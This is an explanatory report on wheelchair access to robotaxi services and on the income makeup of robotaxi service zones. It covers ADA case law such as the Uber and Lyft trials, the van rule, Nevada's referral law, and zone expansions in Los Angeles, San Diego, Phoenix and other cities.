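If a robotaxi company has one available car per square mile, the nearest one is about 2 minutes away on average. If only 1 car in 20 had a ramp, the nearest accessible car would be √20, or about 4.5, times as far away. That is an average of about 9 minutes, even if drivers accepted every request.

The company could shorten the wait by keeping more accessible vans idle, but it would need as many free vans as free cars to bring the wait down to 2 minutes. A small separate fleet therefore means either long waits or a lot of expensive idle time. This is the best practical argument for putting a ramp on every car. The cost per car may be high, but any free car could then serve the next customer.

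#### What the published figures show

Waymo's help page gives no waiting times or completion rates for its wheelchair-accessible vans. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of Waymo's filings, shows that the company fulfilled 95.5 percent of 3.9 million trip requests in California in the last quarter of 2025. It has no separate figure for the vans, and even very poor van service would barely affect the overall rate. If 4,000 of those requests had been for vans and half had failed, the overall rate would have dropped by about 0.05 percentage points.

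California asks for better information. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* counts WAV rides requested, rides fulfilled, requests that failed because no van was available and requests that the operator denied. A researcher could estimate how many riders canceled or failed to appear by subtracting the other three counts from the number of rides requested. But the reporting doesn't include waiting times, so a van that takes an hour to arrive counts the same as one that takes five minutes.

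Uber's and Lyft's WAV services receive closer scrutiny under a separate California program. When Uber asks the CPUC to credit its spending on these rides, it has to report how many trips it completed, how many drivers did not accept, and how many the passenger or driver canceled. It also has to break down requests and completed trips by census tract, which would show whether vans avoid certain neighborhoods. The program's response-time benchmarks don't apply to Waymo, because the CPUC licenses robotaxis under different rules.

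Those benchmarks caused a dispute about which trips to count. Streetsblog's *The controversy over how to regulate wheelchair service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) described a CPUC rule that let a company qualify for an exemption if it met a second condition and at least 80 percent of its *completed* WAV trips met the response-time standard in four consecutive quarters. Disability advocates wanted the CPUC to count *requested* trips, which they believed the law required.

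Counting only completed trips can greatly overstate how often riders get a van on time. Suppose 100 people request a van and the company completes 60 trips, 50 of them on time. The company passes because 83 percent of its completed trips were on time, yet only half of the people who requested a van got one on time. The rule can even reward lateness, because a late trip drops out of the calculation if the rider cancels. Any standard for robotaxi companies would need to measure on-time trips as a share of all requests.

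A low number of requests may mean that few people need a van, or that people who need one have stopped asking because they don't expect one to come.

### Is there really no suitable vehicle?

In 2022 a Waymo representative told the magazine New Mobility that the company was "focused on building a driver, not a vehicle," Girnus recounts. By July 2026 Waymo had a more specific explanation, telling the District of Columbia Council that it had found no electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and met its requirements for adding self-driving equipment.

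A car with no driver needs backup steering, braking and power in case the main systems fail, and places to mount sensors with a clear view. Most accessible vans are ordinary passenger vehicles that a small specialist firm has cut open and rebuilt. Waymo would have to prove that the altered body still performed safely with all its equipment on board. It would also need a way to secure the wheelchair and fasten the rider's seat belt without a driver, who can do both in an ordinary accessible van.

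Waymo's argument is weakest for the Ojai, its next vehicle. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, developed the Ojai with Waymo as a robotaxi, so Waymo had some say in its doors, floor and roof. Geely also owns the London Electric Vehicle Company, which makes the current London taxi, so it already knew how to build an accessible taxi. The London taxi has a built-in ramp and is about 74 inches tall, roughly the height given by the doorway calculation. Every licensed black cab in London has to be wheelchair-accessible.

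The London taxi is only a partial counterexample to Waymo's argument, since it gets much of its range from a gasoline engine that recharges a fairly small battery. But fully electric vans also show that floor batteries do not rule out wheelchair access. Nissan's electric van became the basis for a wheelchair-accessible London cab in 2019, and Kia has developed an accessible version of its electric PV5 van with a ramp at the side door.

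A robotaxi doesn't have to be electric either. Until 2023 Waymo carried passengers in Phoenix in Chrysler Pacifica minivans. The gasoline Pacifica is one of the most common vehicles for wheelchair conversions in the United States, but Waymo used the plug-in hybrid, whose battery is under the middle seats, where a converter would lower the floor. California won't require new robotaxis to be electric until 2030. Waymo could have used the gasoline version for a few accessible cars, though this would have conflicted somewhat with its environmental promises.

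All of these vehicles have a driver to put out the ramp, tighten the straps and check the belt. The companies have a good case that nobody has yet shown how to do this safely without an attendant, but a much weaker one that they can't find a vehicle with a ramp and enough headroom. A company could already put self-driving equipment on an accessible van and send an attendant along. That would save little or nothing on wages, which probably explains why the idea appeals more to public agencies than to Waymo.

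#### Cars bought now will run for years

Advocates' strongest argument is that cars entering service now will be in use for years. In August 2026, Nevada's regulators approved up to 1,000 driverless cars for Waymo, 1,000 for Uber's subsidiary Aviari and 5,000 for Tesla. If a robotaxi lasts seven years, one that joins these fleets in 2027 will still be carrying passengers in 2033.

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars today and adds 3,000 a year. If it introduces its first accessible model in 2030, and one in ten of that year's new cars has a ramp, then 300 of its 15,000 cars, or 2 percent, will be accessible at the end of the year. The nearest accessible car would be about seven times as far away as the nearest ordinary car. Starting the design work three years earlier would have shortened that distance far more than buying a few extra vans in 2030.

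Some wheelchair users in Washington also doubt that a company will hurry to develop an accessible vehicle if it is free to launch without one. Waymo's record gives their doubt some support. In the four years between its statement to New Mobility and its statement to the council, the company grew from a small service to more than a dozen cities and introduced a new vehicle without a ramp.

Brickl's larger fear is that robotaxis will weaken the accessible transportation that already exists. The human-driven vans depend on taxi companies and drivers who also earn money from passengers who can walk. If those passengers switch to robotaxis, fewer drivers will be available for the trips that robotaxis can't take, and this harm would not appear in a robotaxi company's statistics.

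London has more to lose because its taxi fleet is already accessible. *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports that disabled campaigners there have raised concerns about the safety and accessibility of the city's driverless taxi trials, and that they see the technology as a distraction from making public transport accessible. Wheelchair users in London can now hail the same cabs as everyone else. If cars without ramps take enough of the cab drivers' customers, they could end up waiting for a special van.

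## What disability law requires of a driverless fleet

American federal law is less strict than London's rule that every licensed cab must accommodate a wheelchair. A company with a thousand robotaxis and no ramps may still comply, depending on what kind of vehicle it buys and what else it offers people who can't board.

### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 bans discrimination against disabled people by employers, by state and local governments and, under its Title III, by private businesses that serve the public. One provision of Title III covers companies whose main business is transporting people. Federal regulations apply it to taxis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026), a briefing for Congress. A company that the provision covers has to:

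- serve disabled people on equal terms with other customers;
- make reasonable modifications to its policies where disabled people need them;
- drop eligibility rules that screen out disabled people, unless the service needs those rules;
- remove physical and communication barriers where it can readily do so;
- carry service animals and stow folding wheelchairs and walkers;
- charge disabled riders nothing extra.

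A *reasonable modification* changes how a company runs its service. For example, Uber charged a fee when riders took more than a few minutes to reach the car, even if a disability had slowed them down. After the Justice Department sued, Uber agreed to waive the fee for riders who certify that they need more time, and more than 65,000 customers received compensation. A company can refuse a modification that would "fundamentally alter" its service.

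The ADA does not require any company to buy accessible automobiles, so a wheelchair user almost certainly can't use it to demand ramps on Waymo's Jaguars. It also does not require a company to extend its service area to any particular neighborhood.

The remedies under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act depend on who sues. Individuals who win can get a court order and their legal costs, but not damages. The Justice Department can seek damages for the people affected and a civil penalty.

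### How wheelchair users lost to Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft first argued that the transportation rules didn't apply to them because they sold software. By that reasoning, a cab company that dispatches its taxis by radio would also be a technology company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in *Crawford v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2021), quoting an earlier ruling that Uber "does not simply sell software; it sells rides."

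The plaintiffs were three men who used electric wheelchairs, Scott Crawford in Jackson, Mississippi, and Stephan Namisnak and Francis Falls in New Orleans. Falls once could not find an accessible vehicle after a night out with friends, tried to roll home and was hit by a car. The three men wanted Uber to offer UberWAV, its wheelchair-accessible service, in their cities. At the time of the trial, UberWAV ran in 11 other cities and cost riders the same as an ordinary Uber.

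In *Crawford v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2022), Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Uber. The case depended on a quote that Uber had obtained from a company that runs accessible vans. The company quoted $800,000 a year for service in New Orleans, or about $400 a ride, and $550,000 a year in Jackson, or about $1,000 a ride.

Most of that money would have paid for vans and drivers to wait between rides. The New Orleans quote covered 300 hours a week of a van and driver at $52.21 an hour, or 15,600 hours a year. At $400 a ride, $800,000 pays for about 2,000 rides, so a van and driver would have been on duty for nearly eight hours per ride. The city would still have had only three vans, and none late at night. Seeborg decided that the service was too limited to justify the cost.

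Uber did lose some arguments that robotaxi companies might want to use. It claimed that accessible service in new cities would fundamentally alter its business, but Seeborg pointed out that Uber already offered such service elsewhere. It also claimed that a modification has to be almost free to be reasonable. Seeborg disagreed, and thought that courts should treat access to transportation differently from access to a museum or an amusement park. He added that a similar suit could succeed with better evidence.

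The plaintiffs' evidence on cost was weak. Uber had asked only one company for a quote, weeks before trial, and Seeborg thought the figure might well be inflated, but the plaintiffs had no reliable alternative. Their expert suggested adding 10 cents to every Uber fare in New Orleans, which would have raised $500,000 a year on about 5 million trips. A 16-cent fee would have covered the full $800,000 if no riders left, but nobody had shown how many would switch to a competitor that didn't charge it.

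#### The Westchester case

Harriet Lowell, who uses a motorized scooter, lives in White Plains, just north of New York City. Lyft offers accessible rides in nine American cities, but not there. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Lowell v. Lyft, Inc.* (2026), Lyft has never started the service anywhere without a legal requirement or a subsidy. Lowell and a local disability organization sued Lyft in 2017 and lost after a four-day trial. The appeals court upheld that result on August 27, 2026.

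The plaintiffs had asked Lyft to show the accessible option in its Westchester app, ask drivers whether they had accessible vehicles, and pay those drivers bonuses. Under their proposal, these drivers could carry other passengers between accessible trips, but Lyft would send them first to people who needed a ramp. The trial judge found no proof that any of this would produce actual rides. Showing the option in the app doesn't add accessible vehicles. Lyft had also asked more than 26,000 drivers around Philadelphia and Delaware, got fewer than 130 replies, and ended up with one driver who used an accessible vehicle on its platform.

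The plaintiffs' strongest evidence was that 527 accessible vehicles on Lyft's platform had entered Westchester in one month, probably from New York City. Wheelchair Travel's *Lyft Access Trial Concludes, Verdict Weighs on Judge* reported that Lyft's system did not let them pick up wheelchair users in the county. But a driver who drops someone off in White Plains may not want to wait there for another passenger. The judge gave no weight to the experts' estimate that over 500 such drivers could be available, because it relied partly on unverified assumptions.

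Under the appeals court's decision, plaintiffs have to prove that their proposed modification would work. Beyond that, they need only offer a plausible plan whose costs don't clearly exceed its benefits, and the company then has to prove that the modification is unreasonable. The court did not decide whether accessible service would fundamentally alter Lyft's business.

The Congressional Research Service found three such cases that went to trial, and the companies won all of them. In the third, also against Lyft, the lowest estimate of the cost was $622 a ride.

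#### The Justice Department's suits

The Justice Department has concentrated on people who can ride in an ordinary car. In September 2025 it sued Uber, seeking $125 million for riders who had complained of discrimination. It alleged that drivers routinely refused people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, that Uber charged some of them cancellation fees for the refused trips, and that some riders who needed the front seat because of a disability could not get it.

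Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing again that it was a technology company and that any fault lay with the drivers. On March 5, 2026, the court refused. It found that the government had alleged enough control by Uber over its drivers for the case to continue.

The suit was still pending in November, when the government filed a similar one against Lyft for $53 million (Justice Department, November 9, 2026). The government alleges in its complaint that Lyft drivers twice refused a ride to David Tatel, a former federal appeals judge, because of his guide dog, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Lyft Drivers 'Insult And Demean' Disabled Riders*.

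Earlier settlements seem to have changed little. Uber settled with the National Federation of the Blind in 2016 and agreed to drop drivers who knowingly refused riders with service animals. When the monitoring period ended four years later, the court found that incidents had fallen, "albeit only slightly." In 2020 Lyft paid $82,000 and promised to train its drivers to take folding wheelchairs, but the government is now suing it over drivers who refuse them.

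### Defenses for a company that owns its cars

A robotaxi company would have trouble using the arguments about independent drivers. Waymo has called itself a technology company, but it owns the cars, sets the fares and decides where each car goes. If its cars don't wait for slow walkers, or it charges a fee when a dog sheds, that is Waymo's policy. Responsibility is harder to divide in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber takes the booking and Waymo's car makes the trip, but the California court treated Uber as a transportation company.

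Lyft's defense in Westchester also depended on its drivers being independent, because it couldn't order them to buy accessible vans or to wait in White Plains. In New York City, it helped drivers rent accessible vans, but those drivers spent only 2 percent of their time on accessible rides. A robotaxi company decides how many vehicles to buy and can keep an accessible one waiting wherever it likes, so a shortage of accessible vehicles in its fleet is largely its own choice.

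The ADA largely permits that choice when the vehicles are automobiles. This exemption is probably the companies' strongest defense, and it applies with or without a human driver. Wheelchair users could still ask for human-driven vans as a modification to the service. Waymo already arranges these in some cities, which weakens any claim that doing so elsewhere would fundamentally alter its business. The argument would then be about cost, as it was in New Orleans, because Waymo would also be paying drivers to wait for a small number of riders. Its savings on other trips might not convince a judge that the cost was reasonable. In the earlier Lyft case, the judge wrote that even "a vast bottom line" did not make an exorbitant modification reasonable.

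Plaintiffs who asked instead for ramps on driverless cars would have to prove that this would work, and nobody has yet shown how to secure a large power wheelchair in a car without an attendant's help. Courts have refused to order companies to find a solution by trial and error. The Congressional Research Service notes that this may make it hard for plaintiffs to win when a new technology has no developed solutions for disabled people.

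#### Who loads the folding wheelchair?

Federal taxi rules count refusing to help stow a mobility device as discrimination, but a driverless car has no one to help. If a rider can walk to the back seat but can't lift her 35-pound wheelchair into the trunk, an Uber driver who refuses to load it could be breaking the law. It seems odd if Waymo can legally leave her at the curb because its cars have no driver.

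Waymo could reasonably argue that putting an attendant in every car would fundamentally alter a driverless service. Sending her a car with a human driver is a much smaller change and doesn't require a ramp. Waymo's human-driven service already accepts riders like her in some cities. Where the company has no such service, she may have a better case than someone who needs a ramp, because an ordinary car with a willing driver is easy to find and costs far less than an accessible van.

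### Is the Ojai a van?

The ADA treats vans differently from automobiles. Any new van with fewer than eight seats that a transportation company buys or leases must be accessible to wheelchair users, unless the company can show that its system as a whole gives them service equivalent to what the general public gets.

Under this *van rule*, a company that buys inaccessible vans has to prove that it already serves wheelchair users equally well. Lowell, by contrast, had to prove that her proposals would produce rides in Westchester. If the rule covers Waymo's Ojai, it could be the most useful part of the ADA for people who need a ramp.

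The statute does not define "van." The Ojai has sliding doors and a flat floor, and the technology press usually calls it a van. Waymo could reply that everyday usage doesn't determine a legal category, and that the Ojai is a roomy automobile that carries a few people, as a taxi does. It might cite Seeborg's 2022 ruling, in which he found no proof that "van" and "minivan" meant the same thing. But he was interpreting Uber's list of permitted vehicles, which banned vans and accepted minivans, so his finding is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

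An argument from the wording of the statute favors the riders. If Congress had used "automobile" broadly enough to include vans, the exemption for automobiles would cover every van and the van rule would have no effect. The word therefore has to mean something narrower, such as a sedan or an SUV, and a tall vehicle with sliding doors looks more like the vans that Congress regulated separately. A judge might still look at the number of seats or at how the manufacturer certified the vehicle.

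Zoox's vehicle, in which passengers sit facing each other, doesn't fit "automobile" or "van" well. That may not matter, because the ADA has a similar rule for new vehicles that are neither automobiles nor small vans, with the same exception for on-demand services that provide equivalent service. Zoox would need to show that its vehicle is an automobile to escape both rules.

The plaintiffs in the Uber case also made a claim under the van rule, but Seeborg rejected it before trial, so the trial produced no evidence on it. Waymo's case would be simpler in one respect because Waymo, unlike Uber, buys its own fleet.

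#### What counts as equivalent service

Under Department of Transportation regulations, service for disabled riders is compared with service for everyone else on several points, including response time, fares, area served, hours, limits on capacity, and how people get information and make reservations. Disabled riders should get the service in the most integrated setting that suits their needs, which means alongside other people as far as possible.

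A company could meet this standard without putting a ramp on every vehicle. In San Francisco, customers can book an accessible van in Waymo's app, and Waymo would have a fairly good case if the vans cost the same and arrived about as quickly as its other cars. But a small separate fleet usually means longer waits, and Waymo would have to show that its vans avoid them. Its Las Vegas arrangement would be hard to call equivalent, since wheelchair users there have to phone a taxi company themselves.

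The distinction between vans and automobiles could also discourage companies from buying vehicles that are easier to get into. If the van rule applies to the Ojai, which is easier to transfer into than the Jaguar, a company could avoid the rule by buying more cramped cars. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab is very probably an automobile, in which case Tesla would have no duty under the van rule however many it built.

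### Nevada's law and Kelsey Brickl's petition

The question matters most in Las Vegas, where Waymo opened with its first fleet made up mainly of Ojais, Herger noted. Under Nevada's own robotaxi law, *Chapter 706B*, a company must let passengers say that they need a wheelchair-accessible driverless car. If it can't provide one, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available." Streetsblog described the law as a duty to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request, which is more than the law requires.

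A company that owns no accessible vehicle can comply by referring riders who need one to another provider, and if none is available, it may owe them nothing more under that section. The law also forbids charging more because of a physical disability, but only for the company's own driverless rides, so a taxi company that takes the referral can charge its own fare. The federal van rule would be much stricter if it applied, because a referral satisfies it only if the resulting service is equivalent.

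On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority voted to let Waymo, Tesla and Uber's subsidiary Aviari carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), the companies had to meet the state's accessibility requirements, among other conditions, before starting service. The authority's staff had to verify that they had done so before issuing the permits.

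Six days later, Brickl asked the authority to make her a party to Waymo's case, reconsider the approval and pause the rollout until the company showed how it would serve people like her. She wanted to know which providers Waymo would refer riders to, and whether they could carry a heavy power wheelchair, since one company she had tried could not take hers.

The authority told Girnus that only parties to a case could challenge a decision through the agency and that anyone else would have to go to court. Brickl called the barriers "deliberate and circular." She lives in New York and said her disabilities made emergency litigation in Nevada unrealistic. Streetsblog reported that state law gives people 15 days to ask for a reversal, which would have made her request timely. Both accounts could be correct if only parties can make that request, but then a member of the public who learns of a case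 after the vote can challenge the decision only by suing.

The authority's spokesperson called accessibility a "compliance item" that the authority would address before issuing the final permit, and gave no details. Waymo promised to comply and said it was considering how to go beyond Nevada's requirements in Las Vegas.

The permit depended on staff checking the conditions first, so they presumably accepted Waymo's accessibility arrangements before the service opened to the public on September 14. McCarthy reported in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* that Waymo had added the airport by October 22. Most visitors can now take a robotaxi from there to the Strip, the trip Brickl had struggled to book. Waymo's help page lists taxi numbers that wheelchair users can call, which is probably all that Nevada's law requires.

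Brickl also argued that the approval itself conflicted with federal disability law. That claim would be difficult to prove. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim against New York City's taxi regulator, holding that the city did not violate the ADA merely by licensing inaccessible taxis. The decision doesn't bind courts in Nevada, but a judge there would probably consider it. A suit against Waymo under the van rule looks more promising, because it would challenge the company's own vehicle purchases rather than the state's approval.

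Waymo needs the state authority's approval to change its geofence, and when it applies, the authority could ask how long wheelchair users wait for the taxis. The authority would need a stronger law, or perhaps a new regulation, to require anything better than a referral.

### New York City's stricter rule

New York City requires companies such as Uber and Lyft either to dispatch accessible vehicles themselves or to work with a dispatcher that does. Uber, Lyft and Via therefore pool accessible vehicles with taxi and limousine companies, so one company's request can go to another's van. Seeborg thought the plaintiffs couldn't recreate this arrangement in New Orleans because Uber had no power to make its competitors join.

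The rule also avoids the problem with the proposed 10-cent fee. If one company raises its fares to pay for accessible vans, its customers can switch to a cheaper rival. When every company has to contribute, none gains by refusing. That matters because demand for these rides is small. Even in New York, only about one in a thousand Lyft rides uses an accessible vehicle.

Companies respond to such rules. Uber was considering accessible service in New Orleans while the city debated requiring it. Uber lobbied against the requirement, and when the city declined to adopt it, Uber immediately dropped New Orleans from its list of priorities. Lyft has accessible vehicles in New York City because the city requires them, and some of those drive into Westchester, where Lowell still can't book one.

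## Who lives inside the zones in cities with robotaxis

The Americans with Disabilities Act lets a company choose which neighborhoods it serves, and critics say that robotaxi companies have chosen wealthy ones. Anyone can test this for a given city by comparing a service map with census data, but very few people have published the results.

### Laying the service map over the census

The US Census Bureau divides the country into *tracts* of around 4,000 people. Its American Community Survey estimates income, race, disability and car ownership in every tract. A researcher can trace the boundary of a robotaxi service area from the company's app, find the tracts inside it, and compare their residents with the people outside. Transit access is harder to measure because it depends on where buses and trains stop and how often they come.

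Some census tracts straddle the zone boundary. If a quarter of a tract's land is inside the zone, the usual shortcut is to count a quarter of its residents, or 1,000 people out of 4,000. That overcounts when the quarter inside is a park or a row of warehouses. Census blocks are much smaller and give a better head count, but the Census Bureau doesn't publish income for them.

Adding up demographic data across areas can also produce errors, which *Analyzing Access to Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) Locations in California* (2026) illustrates with driver's license offices instead of robotaxis. The income data gave the percentage of households in each of ten brackets, so the researchers multiplied each percentage by the area's number of households before combining areas. Otherwise, a ZIP code with 500 households would count as much as one with 15,000. The race data listed seven categories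 that add up to the whole population, plus a separate count of Hispanic residents, who can be of any race. Adding all eight columns would count Hispanic residents twice, so a tract of 4,000 people, 2,500 of them Hispanic, would appear to have 6,500.

#### Which places to compare with

The result can flip with the choice of comparison area. Suppose that a zone lies entirely inside a city of 800,000 people, in a county of 3 million:

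| Area | Residents | Poor residents | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the zone | 300,000 | 60,000 | 20% |
| Rest of the city | 500,000 | 140,000 | 28% |
| Everywhere in the county outside the zone | 2,700,000 | 390,000 | 14% |

A robotaxi zone can be richer than the rest of its city but poorer than the rest of its county, so a critic who reports the first and a company that replies with the second can both be correct. The city is the better comparison for seeing which of several dense neighborhoods the company picked, and the county is better for seeing who in the region has service at all. In California, the zone can also be compared with the whole area the company had permission to serve, since it chose to serve only part of it. But the company also chose which area to apply for, so this comparison leaves out any district it never asked to serve.

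The researcher then has to repeat the calculation each time the zone expands. Suppose the zone in the example expands to include another 100,000 city residents, 5,000 of them poor. The share of the city's poor people with service rises from 30 to 32.5 percent, and the share of everyone else rises from 40 to about 56 percent. More poor people have service than before, but the gap between the two shares has more than doubled.

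#### People who are there only by day

The census counts people where they live. A downtown tract may have 3,000 residents and 60,000 workers, many of them cleaners, cooks and guards who live miles away. Robotaxis can take these workers across downtown at lunchtime but can't take them home to a neighborhood outside the zone, because both ends of a trip have to be inside it.

The Census Bureau also publishes counts of workers by the block where they live and the block where they work, split into three wage bands. A researcher could use these counts to calculate the share of low-wage commutes that begin and end inside the zone, and compare it with the share for well-paid workers. This would be a better measure of access to jobs than a count of residents.

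#### From neighborhoods to people

A tract's demographics don't show who rides robotaxis there. If 40 percent of a tract's residents are poor, all of its robotaxi trips could still come from the other 60 percent, or from visitors. The mistake of inferring individuals' traits from group averages is the *ecological fallacy*. *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility* avoids it by simulating individual workers instead of comparing neighborhoods. For real riders, researchers can avoid it only by asking them or using the company's account records.

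### San Francisco

San Francisco has the best neighborhood data. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco*, a 2025 project, combined census and land-use data with monthly counts of the robotaxi trips that started and ended in each census tract from September 2023 to August 2024. Tracts had more trips if they were walkable, had many jobs, or mixed homes with shops and offices. They had fewer if they were *disadvantaged communities*, a state label that combines pollution with poverty and other hardships, or *equity priority communities*, the regional planners' label for places with many low-income or otherwise underserved residents.

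The geofence explains little of this, because Waymo's zone covered nearly all of San Francisco for most of that year. Distance from the cars is also a poor explanation, because Waymo had its Toland Street depot in the Bayview, which has some of the city's disadvantaged tracts.

Several things could explain this pattern. Waymo admitted riders from a waiting list until June 2024, and people who sign up early for a robotaxi probably aren't representative of the city. Its fares were also higher than Uber's. The study counted only completed trips, so it couldn't distinguish low demand from poor service. It also found that largely the same factors drive ordinary ride-hailing trips, so part of the pattern predates robotaxis.

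Oakland and Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco, were in the last batch of places where Waymo sought permission to operate, after the Peninsula and San José. Both are poorer than San Francisco. Oakland is also dense, and it is closer to San Francisco than Palo Alto is, so neither density nor distance explains why it came so late. The bridge might, because the short route from San Francisco to Oakland is a freeway, and Waymo was slow to carry the public on freeways. The August 2026 decision approved service in Oakland but did not launch it.

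San José's transportation department has tried to influence where robotaxi companies operate in the city by pointing them to the city's Equity Atlas, which maps communities with greater needs and fewer resources, according to Lorinc's *Robotaxis raise complex questions about safety, climate, and transit*. California cities have no power to make companies act on such maps.

### Los Angeles

In *How Do Self-Driving Vehicles Like Waymo Impact Urban Mobility*, Moulds argues that Waymo's Los Angeles service covered Santa Monica, Beverly Hills and Century City but not South or East Los Angeles, where many low-income people live. The paper, written around early 2025, draws on Native feminism and infrastructure studies and is mostly an argument about land and power. Its evidence about income is a map of Waymo's coverage from a trade publication and a map of poverty by census tract from Wikimedia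 Commons. Moulds compared the two by eye and did not count the residents inside and outside the zone.

The zone's actual history runs as follows:

| Date | Square miles | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 63 | Santa Monica to downtown Los Angeles |
| August 2024 | 79 | Added Marina del Rey, Playa Vista, Chinatown and more of Hollywood |
| June 2025 | Over 120 | Added Playa del Rey, Ladera Heights, Echo Park and Silver Lake |
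| October 2026 | Larger again | Added Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach and part or all of Torrance |

Moulds is right that the Westside, the richest large part of the city, had service from the start. But a zone that runs from Santa Monica to downtown also includes Koreatown, a crowded district of renters with incomes well below the county's average, and Skid Row, where thousands of people are homeless. The paper's list omits both. It also mistakenly names Pasadena among the wealthy areas served. Pasadena is in the San Gabriel Valley, and Waymo still didn't operate there in mid-2026, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*. The paper also counts the Inland Empire among the poor places that Waymo ignored, but that region starts about 40 miles east of downtown and contains many prosperous suburbs, and no robotaxi company served any part of it.

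The claim about South Los Angeles is harder to settle because the area, roughly 50 square miles, has no official border, and the zone's southern edge ran close to it. Ladera Heights, which Waymo added in 2025, is just to the west, but it is one of the wealthiest mostly Black communities in the country, so its inclusion is weak evidence about service in poorer neighborhoods nearby.

The critics have a stronger case on the eastern side. LAist listed Southeast L.A., the San Fernando Valley and most of the rest of the county as without service in mid-2026, more than two years after Waymo's first public rides in Los Angeles. Southeast L.A. is a group of small cities, such as Huntington Park, Bell and South Gate, whose residents are mostly Latino and mostly working class.

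Waymo's next expansion did not include Huntington Park. In late October the company extended the zone down the coast to Torrance, as MyNewsLA's *Waymo Expands Into South Bay* (2026) reported. The new area includes Redondo Beach and Manhattan Beach, one of the richest cities in the county. Density does not explain this choice, since Huntington Park had about 18,000 residents per square mile at the 2020 census, compared with about 11,500 in Redondo Beach and about 7,000 in Torrance. Huntington Park is also only a few miles from downtown, which was already in the zone.

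Income could explain the sequence, since people on the coast can pay more and take more trips to restaurants and the beach. Other factors could also explain it. Southeast L.A. has freight railroad crossings and heavy truck traffic, which may be hard for the cars, and the South Bay wraps around the approach to Los Angeles International Airport, a valuable destination for any taxi company. Waymo has not published its reasons. Still, the sequence fits the critics' account better than it fits the theory that companies just follow density, and it is the most informative comparison available in any city.

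Moulds's paper overstates its case about the early map, which covered both rich and poor districts, but it was more accurate about what would happen next. Nobody seems to have published the tract-by-tract calculation needed to quantify either point.

### Phoenix

Phoenix is the oldest robotaxi market, so it should be the best test of whether poorer districts eventually get service. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of suburbs around Chandler, southeast of Phoenix. Chandler has wide, well-marked streets, little rain and household incomes well above those in Phoenix. Downtown Phoenix got public service in 2022, so people in the poor neighborhoods near the center waited about two years.

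The largest expansion whose added areas are on record came in June 2024, when the zone grew to 315 square miles. It added desert attractions, golf courses and downtown Mesa, according to The Robot Report. Downtown Mesa is considerably poorer than the resort area of north Scottsdale, so the expansion took in both low-income and high-income areas.

After that, the Phoenix zone nearly stopped growing. Planning Magazine still put it at about 315 square miles in mid-2026, and by September it had reached 350, up 11 percent in more than two years. Meanwhile, Waymo was opening service in a dozen other cities, including Nashville and Tampa, so households just outside the 2024 Phoenix boundary were competing with those cities for cars.

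No demographic comparison of the Phoenix zone appears to have been published, though one would be fairly easy to do. A good test would compare Maryvale, a large, mostly Latino and low-income district in west Phoenix, with suburbs of similar density on the east side, where the service began.

### San Diego, Austin and Atlanta

San Diego's first zone, which opened in September 2026, stretched from Logan Heights to Pacific Beach and from Sunset Cliffs to Normal Heights, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). Logan Heights, a mostly Latino, low-income neighborhood next to the shipyards, got service on the same day as the beach districts.

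By mid-November the zone had grown from 50 to roughly 90 square miles. The new territory is to the north, in middle-income Clairemont; University City, which has a large university; and La Jolla, where the houses are among the most expensive in the country. The poorer districts near the Mexican border are at the other end of the city. As in Los Angeles, the first zone was economically mixed and the next addition leaned toward wealthier areas, though in San Diego the addition came only two months later.

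The robotaxi zones in Austin and Atlanta included lower-income neighborhoods from the start. Austin's opened in March 2025 with 37 square miles, from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis, a poor and historically Latino neighborhood in the southeast. Four months later it grew to 90 square miles, with additions including Franklin Park, another low-income area in the southeast, and the Domain, an upscale shopping district in the north. Atlanta's first 65 square miles, in June 2025, ran from Buckhead, the city's richest district, to Capitol View, a mostly Black neighborhood southwest of downtown where incomes are lower.

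These lists of neighborhoods are only suggestive, because an announcement would name both Capitol View and Buckhead even if the zone covered just a corner of Capitol View and all of Buckhead. No one seems to have published the incomes of people inside and outside the zones for any of the three cities.

### Wuhan

In the American cities, a company proposes the boundary, and in some of them a state agency approves it. In Wuhan, the local government designates the roads that driverless cars may use, and Baidu's Apollo Go chooses its pickup and drop-off points along them.

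Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022. The service covered 5 square miles of the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone, a district southwest of the center that the city built up around car factories. Industrial policy, rather than neighborhood income, seems to have decided the starting point. The district had an interest in attracting the technology, and it had wide new roads.

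The city then opened more roads in batches. By the end of 2023, according to official figures, the open roads reached an area of about 1,200 square miles with over 7.7 million people, more than half of Wuhan's population. This is closer to an approved area than a service area, because a person can live inside it and still be a long walk from the nearest pickup point. No comparison of incomes along the open roads and away from them seems to be available.

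### Where the next square miles go

In the last week of October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five markets, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The five had roughly 620 square miles between them in September, so their combined area grew by about 40 percent in a week. The Bay Area was one of them. The other four were:

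| Market | Square miles in September | What the expansion added |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Over 120 | The coast from Manhattan Beach to Torrance |
| San Diego | 50 | Clairemont, University City and La Jolla |
| Nashville | 60 | Territory to the south, as far as the zoo |
| Orlando | 60 | Nearly double the coverage on the east side, and more of downtown |

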